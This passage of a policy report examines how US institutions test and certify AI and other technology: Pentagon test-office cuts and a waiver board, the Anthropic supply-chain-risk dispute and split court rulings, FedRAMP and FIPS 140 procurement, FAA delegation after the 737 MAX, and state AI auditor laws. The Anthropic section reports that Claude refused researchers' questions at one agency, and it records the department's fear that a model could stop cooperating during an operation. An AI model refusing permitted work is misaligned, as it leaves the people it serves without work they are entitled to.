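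| Source of the count | Before the memo | Ordered or in place by June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking Defense | 126 civilian positions, 106 filled | 30 | – |
| GAO's table, added up | 89 civilian positions | 30 | 45 |
| Defence official in Military Times | 82 civilians and 12 military | 30 civilians and 15 military | – |

The office lost between 63 and 76 percent of its civilian staff or posts, depending on the starting figure, and had regained only 15 posts by January 2026. The loss of contractors may have mattered as much. Even at $250,000 a post, cutting 96 posts would save only $24 million a year, so most of the $300 million presumably had to come from elsewhere. The non-profit Institute for Defense Analyses had supplied analysts and kept the office's test data. When its contract stopped, the remaining staff had trouble accessing that data for about two months.

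The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 a year later, after four years in which it never dropped below 237. Some programmes had finished their tests, and the department had cancelled or merged others, so the drop does not mean that 92 weapons went untested. But the office also decided that some programmes no longer needed oversight, at a time when it had far fewer staff to provide it.

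The cuts were also uneven in ways that matter for AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the reorganisation eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, while the cyber and space units recovered faster than most. The office also lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals. Junior officials may now find it harder to get a general to listen when they report that his weapon does not work.

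GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults, though Military Times notes that the auditors identified no confirmed case. That is limited reassurance, because an overstretched office is less likely to document faults. The warnings came largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in a larger office, but no one disputes the loss of staff and data.

Staff also feared that the services would use a fast-track route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid operational tests. As of February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. An AI system that the department develops quickly could well take the same route.

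The public can also see less of the office's work. By July 31, 2026, the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The letter's signatories argue that Congress always meant the public to have them. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, but its section on the Director does not require anyone to post it online. A legislature that wants the public to see a tester's findings would do better to require publication in the statute.

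### A board that can waive tests

Hegseth went further in a January 9, 2026, memo on military AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He listed "test and evaluation and certification" and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, which can waive any requirement that no statute imposes. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

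He argues that moving slowly can also kill people. If an adversary's drones improve every month, a unit that waits a year for a perfect counter-drone system may lose soldiers in the meantime. The memo states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is sometimes true, depending on the system. But the memo applies the same preference for speed to a supply chatbot, whose errors waste time, and to a drone, which kills people if it mistakes a bus for a tank.

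The 2025 and 2026 changes affect testing in different ways, but neither removed the central legal requirement, which was still in the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* on November 12, 2026.

| Position in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Abolished in 2025 | The Director's senior deputy posts and the directorate for emerging technologies |
| Open to waiver since January 2026 | Testing, certification and authorisation steps that rest only on the department's own rules |
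| Still required by statute | An operational test before full production of a major weapon, and the Director's report to Congress |

Many of the rules that govern AI fall in the middle row. For example, the department's directive on autonomous weapons calls for rigorous and realistic testing, but it is a policy rather than a law passed by Congress. As the memo is worded, the board could waive parts of it. If it did, the tank-spotting drone would still need an operational test as part of a major programme, but might not as part of a smaller one.

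Hegseth's memo does not require the board to publish its decisions, but the Director's annual report must assess waivers of testing requirements and any concerns they raise. The report on fiscal 2026, due by January 31, 2027, should therefore be the first to cover the board's work. The Director's office has only a third to a half of its former civilian posts, so it may struggle to find out about every waiver.

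### Who evaluates a model for military use?

The January memo names no independent evaluator for commercial AI models. It gives most of the work to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which must arrange with developers for their newest models to reach troops within 30 days of public release. The memo makes developers' ability to meet that schedule a "primary procurement criterion". The same office must write benchmarks for "model objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning, and report each month on how fast its main projects are deploying.

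Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning implies that an office that has to report its speed will be tempted to finish evaluating a model by day 29, even if more time would reveal more errors. The NSA, part of the same department, may have tested the model's cyber abilities before release, but those tests would not show whether the model can plan a supply convoy.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires cross-functional teams to assess AI, a framework for AI cybersecurity, and "sandbox" environments for trying systems out, according to Courtney in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. The board cannot waive these requirements because they are statutory. But a team drawn from several offices is not necessarily independent of the officials who want the system, and requiring the military to assess a model is weaker than requiring it to wait for the result.

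### Two limits on the use of Claude

A supplier might also act as a check on military AI by refusing to sell a model for certain uses. Anthropic tried this with Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In later negotiations, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

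Hegseth's January memo told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also told them to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military applications, but Anthropic kept its two limits.

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth determined that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, although the department could have ended the contract and bought another company's model instead. He relied on section 3252 of Title 10 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Such a designation lets the department order its other contractors to remove the supplier's products from their military work. An aircraft maker whose engineers used Claude to check code for a fighter jet, for instance, might have to find another tool.

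The department then asked contractors to certify that they were not using Anthropic's products and set September 30, 2026, as the deadline for ending all activities that involved the company, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, but a company that wants more military work may act sooner.

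### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court and date | Federal district court in California, August 27 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
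| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

The California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements about AI policy, which the Constitution protects.

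The Washington court could uphold the other designation without contradicting that reading of section 3252, because FASCSA's definition is broader. It covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or otherwise manipulate it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition does not require hostile intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought it does.

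The department's evidence was fairly modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation, and the court's majority found that fear reasonable.

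Other parts of the case were weaker. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, and the company had fixed the refusals that the court cited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That is true of almost any software supplier. The department had also skipped the advance notice that FASCSA requires, but the majority treated the omission as a harmless error.

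The two courts are harder to reconcile on motive. From essentially the same record, the California court saw retaliation for public speech, while the Washington majority found that the FASCSA order had nothing to do with Anthropic's advocacy and followed from its refusal of a contract term.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on November 20. Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since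 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, though, and a rehearing might not change the result.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

The department argues that elected government, rather than a vendor, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's board. A company that sells trucks to the Army does not choose where the Army drives them. If several suppliers each set their own limits, a commander might have to check four contracts before using four programs in one operation.

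This is a strong argument against letting a supplier intervene during an operation. It is weaker against limits that both sides know about before signing, because a supplier that refuses a contract does not overrule the elected government, which can still buy elsewhere. The designation goes further than the argument supports, because it affects other companies' choice of software as well as the department's.

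A supplier's limit can also contain technical information. A crane maker sets a maximum load to show what the crane can bear, not to control the building site. A developer that refuses to let its model fire weapons without human control may be making a judgement about morality, the model's reliability, or both. The department is entitled to overrule the moral judgement within the law, but reliability needs to be tested under realistic conditions by someone who did not build the model and is not trying to buy it. Congress gave that work to the Director in 1983.

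The dispute also shows how a purchaser can treat a safety feature as a defect. CAISI had praised the safeguards on Anthropic's public model, but in the supply chain case the department used a model's refusals as evidence of risk. Both views can be right, since a military researcher may need an answer that a stranger should not get. But a developer that loses business with a very large customer will probably give that customer's view more weight than praise from a tester without power. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling could let the government use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Civilian agencies can use the act too.

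Congress, rather than either side, could decide in law whether the military may use fully autonomous weapons and under what conditions. It could also require the Director to report on an operational test before any such weapon enters service, however small the programme. Under current law, the department can put a weapon into use first and send Congress the report afterwards.

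## Can civilian purchasing rules make safety testing happen?

Civilian agencies buy AI for work such as summarising benefit claims, and most of them have no authority over the companies that make it. They can still refuse to buy a product that has not passed a test, which gives a supplier that wants the sale a reason to get the product tested. The US government already buys encryption and cloud services this way. Its rules for buying AI are newer and require less.

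### When a condition of sale reaches other customers

Suppose a supplier expects a profit of G from federal sales, and the required test costs T. To pass, the supplier must also change its product. The change costs L if the supplier makes it for every customer, some of whom may dislike it, or S if the supplier makes a separate federal version. The federal business is worth keeping if

G > T + min(L, S),

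where min(L, S) is the cheaper of the two options. Other customers get the changed product only if L is less than S.

Suppose a company makes $30 million in profit from federal sales and must spend $2 million on a safety test. If changing the product for all customers costs $10 million and making a separate government version costs $25 million, the company will change the product for everyone. If the separate version costs only $1 million, the company will make that instead, and only the government will benefit. If both options cost more than $28 million, the company will give up federal sales.

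AI developers can often make a separate version for one customer cheaply, by adding a standing instruction or a filter that changes how the model behaves. A purchasing rule about behaviour may therefore do little for other customers. But a test of the underlying model produces information about every product built on it. If a federal test showed that a model could help design a toxin, a hospital using the same model would want to know. With AI, purchasing rules that require testing may therefore help other customers more than rules that require changes in behaviour, as long as someone publishes the results.

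### Encryption that legally doesn't count

A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data, such as a chip in a smart card or a software library. NIST writes the security standard for these modules, FIPS 140, and runs a programme that checks modules against it. NIST cannot order companies to submit their modules, but they are under pressure to do so because federal security law requires their federal customers to follow the standard. An agency that decides information needs encryption must use a validated module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data protected by anything else as unprotected plaintext.

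Agencies cannot waive mandatory standards. The Computer Security Act of 1987 let them do so, but the 2002 security law that replaced it has no such provision, according to an archived NIST page.

A supplier pays an accredited private laboratory to test its module. NIST's programme checks the laboratory's work and issues a numbered certificate, which buyers can look up on a public list. The supplier may call an untested product "compliant", but according to NIST this means only that the supplier believes it meets the standard. Even when a module is validated, buyers have no assurance that the product containing it uses it correctly. The same problem would arise if a government tested a language model but not the benefits software built on it.

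The weak point is the queue for validation. NIST says modules are now too numerous and complex for the staff available at suppliers, laboratories and the programme itself. The programme began accepting modules under the current version of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022. Only 19 had completed validation when the consultancy Corsec described the backlog in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. In February 2024 the programme relaxed the test, which no agency could waive, by offering provisional validation to modules submitted before 2024.

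In September 2025 the list of modules in process had 236 entries, according to conference slides by Lawlor (2025), who put the programme's staff at about 15. He counted seven validations in August and September. At that rate the programme would have needed more than five years to clear the list. Lawlor also reported that the programme planned to have no queue by mid-2026.

The list had 244 entries on July 24, 2026, according to sec-certs, a site that tracks these records (*FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026). That doesn't prove that waits stayed the same, because the list includes modules already under review and the reviewers may be working faster. One Amazon module waited 329 days for its review to start, then reached the final stage 48 days later, in June 2026 (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP entry*). Archer reported "significant and reliable progress" on the backlog in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider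 with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (2026), but his company sells such modules and was waiting for a validation, so it had reason to sound hopeful.

Delay can also make security worse. Repairing a flaw in a validated module may invalidate its certificate, so an agency may have to choose between the repaired version and the validated one. AI developers update their models often, so if an AI scheme took a year to validate one exact version, agencies would be buying a model that the developer's other customers had already replaced. The wait might matter more to a frontier developer than the cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* says a FIPS 140-3 validation can easily cost $200,000 or more, a much heavier burden for a small company.

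### One approval, many agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, examines the security of cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers rather than an agency's. The Obama administration created it in 2011 because agencies were each vetting the same services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, houses the programme.

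The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, set out the current division of authority in *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* (2024). A board sets the requirements but stays out of individual cases. A service can be authorised in two main ways. One or more agencies can assess it and accept the risk, or FedRAMP's director can sign a "program authorization" if no agency has sponsored it.

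Other agencies must presume that the assessment is adequate, although each still signs its own permission to use the service. An agency can depart from the presumption if it shows a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the existing file "wholly or substantially deficient". The presumption saves much repeated work, but any mistakes in a weak assessment carry over to the agencies that reuse it.

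Congress wrote the presumption into law in December 2022. That law will expire in December 2027 unless Congress renews it.

FedRAMP's early record was poor. FedRAMP (2025) reported that it had authorised only a little over 350 services in 13 years and that final authorisation was taking more than a year. Its requirements had also "effectively forced" suppliers to create government versions that cost more and worked less well than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorised in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was aimed at government. In the terms used above, S was smaller than L, so most of the security work probably never reached private customers. OMB's policy is now that FedRAMP should not push suppliers into building separate versions.

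### How Microsoft's service became too common to reject

ProPublica has documented how FedRAMP approved GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data, although FedRAMP's own reviewers did not trust it. The Justice Department assessed the product, authorised it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. The file then went to FedRAMP for final review.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. They started with the email service alone but never got the detail they wanted. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation, and its representative complained that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. The reviewers replied that they were asking only for what they had asked of other suppliers.

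After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP ended the process in October 2023 and told Microsoft to start again. Two months later the Justice Department's chief information officer sided with Microsoft at a meeting with FedRAMP. Her department was already using the service, and leaving it would have been expensive and difficult.

A new team examined GCC High in 2024 and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorised the service on December 26, largely because refusal would have affected the agencies already using it, and attached a report that warned of unknown risks. The public could see the approval but learned of the reviewers' doubts only from ProPublica.

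The purchasing condition failed here because agencies could use the product while the review continued. Each new user made rejection harder, and after almost five years the threat not to buy was no longer believable. An AI tool could become indispensable much faster if thousands of officials used it daily.

### Faster approvals from a smaller office

FedRAMP has since become much quicker. It reports 131 authorisations under its older process in fiscal 2025, more than a third of the total for its first 13 years. A newer process, FedRAMP 20x, relies more on automated evidence and opened to suppliers generally in the summer of 2026. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications for the older process after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). It plans to retire the path through individual agencies along with the older process, which would move more decisions to its central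 office.

ProPublica found that the FedRAMP office had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the programme's lowest in a decade. Former staff told ProPublica that the office had become little more than a rubber stamp. GSA disagrees and says that oversight is now stronger, but it also says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". If so, agencies must judge the risk themselves, and many of them lack the staff to do so.

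The record number of approvals does not show how closely anyone read the files. Outsiders also have less information than before, because in July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publishing how many agencies had reused each authorisation (FedRAMP, 2026), a figure that would indicate how many agencies a mistake could affect.

### What the budget office tells agencies to ask

OMB issued two AI memoranda on April 3, 2025. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers how agencies use AI, and the other covers how they buy it. Both impose duties on agencies, so they affect developers only through what agencies demand as customers. A law review article, *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), calls such tools "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into structures and procedures. Under the purchasing memorandum, for example,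 agencies are to consider requiring new disclosures when a supplier adds AI features to a product already under contract.

In December, OMB issued a third memorandum to carry out Trump's order against "woke AI". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to every large language model an agency buys, except national security systems. It sets two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

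Agencies must ask a supplier for an acceptable use policy, a summary card describing the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. The cards often include known risks and test scores, so a rule about bias may also give a purchasing officer some safety information. But OMB does not require the developer to have run any particular safety test.

An agency that wants more can ask for the supplier's bias evaluations and the methods used. One method is to test pairs of prompts on political topics, such as requests for a speech in favour of a tax cut and another against it, and compare how readily and how well the model writes each. The agency can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal one. These include changes made for the EU's AI Act, even if they made the model safer.

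If a supplier breaks these terms and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract. This penalty is serious, but the supplier produces most of the evidence of its own compliance. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing this self-evaluation and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend these contracts only where practicable, but must do so before using an option to extend them.

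The table compares this memorandum with the two older schemes.

| | Cryptographic modules | FedRAMP | December 2025 AI memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the test | NIST | FedRAMP's board, following NIST standards | The supplier, for bias evaluations |
| Who pays | The supplier | The supplier pays the outside assessor; agencies pay for their own reviews | The supplier, for its own evaluations |
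| Who can waive it | No agency | An agency can try out a service for up to 12 months under a temporary authorisation | No waiver clause, but agencies choose how much extra evidence to request |
| What the public sees | A list of validated modules | A list of authorised services | No duty to publish |

The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### A contract clause about data

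GSA went further in March 2026 with a draft clause for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which many agencies buy. Contracting officers would have had to insert the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined "American AI systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. The draft appeared soon after the government's break with Anthropic.

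GSA published the clause through the comment process for updating Schedule contracts rather than through formal rulemaking, as Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out. That left suppliers little time to respond. After they objected, GSA extended the deadline to April 3 and postponed the clause.

GSA proposed a revised version on June 17 whose narrower title refers to safeguarding data within large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the changes protect trade secrets from the documentation duties and cap a supplier's liability for the cost of decommissioning. GSA would also have to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a breach before ending the contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, according to *GSA Issues a Revised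 Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026).

The revised clause would matter to a citizen whose tax records pass through a chatbot, but protecting data is a different task from finding out what a model can do. A supplier could protect every federal record and still sell a model that is very good at hacking into hospital computer systems.

### CAISI advises the buyers

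GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and compare AI models before they deploy them. Bordoloi (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. The platform started out free, but GSA has decided to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*.

CAISI has signed an agreement with GSA to support this work, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods, while GSA evaluates the models and tests them on real government tasks. ExecutiveGov reported that the two will also write guidelines for assessments before deployment and help agencies measure performance afterwards.

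This division of labour is sensible because CAISI knows how to design an evaluation and a benefits office knows which mistakes would harm its claimants. The agreement could also give CAISI's methods an audience outside the White House now that CAISI has stopped publishing its findings. But advice on methods does not require anyone to reject a model. CAISI would have more influence if GSA required a satisfactory evaluation before a model could be offered on the platform, and still more if GSA published the results.

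### How much the government's custom is worth

Federal civilian agencies are probably a small part of the market for a developer that sells to companies and consumers around the world. G in the formula is then small, so an expensive condition may drive the supplier away. But government approval can be worth more to a supplier than the agencies' own spending. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP's standards, so Microsoft had to meet them to sell its GCC High cloud service to companies such as Boeing. Being listed as under review was also valuable advertising, even before approval.

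Competition policy also limits which tests agencies can require. Under OMB's 2024 policy, an agency can generally make FedRAMP authorisation a condition of winning a contract only if enough suppliers have it for effective competition. Few companies make frontier models. If a similar rule applied to AI safety tests, an agency generally could not require bidders to pass a test that only one developer had passed, even if the test measured the danger well.

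A president can also easily use purchasing conditions for political aims, because changing them doesn't require a new statute. The order behind the December memorandum forbids developers to encode "partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, and a later president could define neutrality differently. Developers might respond with a cheap federal version adjusted after each election. They would have less reason to invest in a lasting safety test if they expected the next administration to drop it. A technical standard from a body such as NIST is harder to rewrite after each election, although the president can influence that body too.

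The hardest problem may be that buyers are in a hurry, since the official who wants the tool often has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The 12-month limit on temporary FedRAMP authorisations helps a little, but it does not apply while a full authorisation is in progress, and GCC High's review lasted almost five years. A firmer rule for AI would cap the number of users until the review ended and require the agency to keep a working alternative, so that it could still reject the tool.

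## Can certification be handed to private auditors?

FedRAMP relies on assessors the supplier pays, and EU law lets a manufacturer hire the notified body that examines its lifts or toys. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, goes further by letting the manufacturer's own employees do much of the certifying. Illinois and California passed laws in 2026 that rely on outside auditors for AI, and six AI companies promised the White House they would hire such auditors.

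### Boeing employees who sign for the FAA

The FAA has used private designees for decades because it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. It used to appoint each designee individually. In 2005 it adopted Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company and the company picks the employees who act for the agency. Boeing received this authority in 2009.

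Boeing writes certification plans, each setting out how it will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. The FAA decides which plans to handle itself. For the others, an engineer employed and paid by Boeing reviews colleagues' tests and calculations and signs on the FAA's behalf that the part complies.

Doing all this work inside government would be expensive. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that his agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do it. He was defending the FAA's own arrangement, but even half that many aerospace specialists would be a lot to recruit.

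Elwell was testifying because two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software, known as MCAS, that adjusted the tail to push the nose down. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. A faulty reading from a single sensor could set it off, as happened on the Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 and the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019.

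The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The agency's flight test staff knew that Boeing had made MCAS stronger, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. An agency that knows too little to judge such plans also cannot sensibly decide which ones to delegate.

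According to the House Transportation Committee's September 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of these delegates who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

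Delegation was not the only cause. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a company can deceive government examiners too. The House committee also reported that FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was basically sound.

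### What Congress changed in 2020

In a law signed about three weeks before the first crash, Congress had told the FAA to delegate more. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegation but tightened it:

- The FAA must approve each new delegate at an aircraft manufacturer and assign its own specialists to advise the delegates.
- Managers who interfere with a delegate's work risk civil penalties, and the company may not stop delegates from contacting the FAA.
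- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

The last rule is the most useful for AI because it requires the agency to understand the unfamiliar part of a design before anyone else certifies it. The rules on interference have helped less than Congress probably hoped. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect delegates' pay and furlough ranking.

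The FAA can also take powers back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing certify that each newly built 737 MAX was fit to fly, and it began to return part of that job only in September 2025. It could do this because it had its own inspectors to take over.

### California recognises auditors but requires no audits

California's first frontier AI law, SB 53, dates from September 2025 and does not require an outside audit. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

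On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who might audit AI systems. The first, SB 813, concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in judging AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for designating them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

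A developer may choose its verifier and pay market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The law does not require audits, so a developer may also hire no one. A verifier has no statutory right to see a model or any records, so its access depends on its contract. If someone later sues over harm from the system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

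An audit would have given developers much more legal protection under the bill's 2025 version. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Fathom, a non-profit group, backed the bill and is listed as its source in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

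The presumption would have given developers strong reasons both to get certified and to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators weakened both incentives by dropping it. They also dropped a state commission on AI safety and, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* shows, a plan for assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out rules on independence:

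- An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that could reasonably impair its independence, although its fee alone does not count.
- It may not audit a system or process that it designed or ran for the client.
- Its staff may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit.

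The third rule would have applied to the offshore inspector who examined an oil company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. Under the enacted version, an auditor can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The agency registers auditors without first testing their competence. An auditor submits a description of its services, its certifications and the standards it uses, and the agency publishes them with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead. The auditor must tell its client about any gaps in its access to evidence, but the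 law does not require anyone to publish the report.

California also assigns incident reports and auditor oversight to different agencies. If a model that passed an audit causes a serious incident, its developer reports it to the emergency office, but the Government Operations Agency decides whether the auditor keeps its status. SB 53 allows the emergency office to share reports with other agencies but does not require it to.

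Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards audit requirements. Her description is fair, because a legislature that later wanted audits would already have a way to recognise auditors.

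### Illinois requires audits but recognises no auditors

Illinois will require large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent in California or New York law. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

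The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not name a body that approves auditors, so there is no list of approved firms from which a bad one could be removed. The developer picks a firm with "demonstrated competence" and pays it. The act prohibits payment that depends on the findings and bars either side from having a financial interest in the other. The attorney general could perhaps argue that an incompetent firm's audit did not count and seek a penalty from the developer.

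The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including full versions of documents that the developer published with redactions. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself.

That may not matter much to the audit as the act defines it, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and disclosures, and the developer writes the framework. Suppose the maker of Plover promises ten cyber tests before each release and runs eight. The auditor should report the two missing tests. But if the company had promised only two easy tests and run both, the auditor could report that it kept its promise, and readers still wouldn't know whether Plover can break into a water company.

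Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency. Even if these officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. Another section exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

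A clean report satisfies the duty to be audited but gives the developer no special protection in court. A bad report brings no automatic penalty, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as skipping the audit or failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

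A developer can also comply by following federal rules that the emergency agency has recognised as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that, unlike the California and New York laws, the Illinois act accepts federal rules only if they too require independent audits.

### New York's office and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish the same kind of framework and to report incidents. It does not require them to hire an auditor, so there are no auditors for the state to recognise. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

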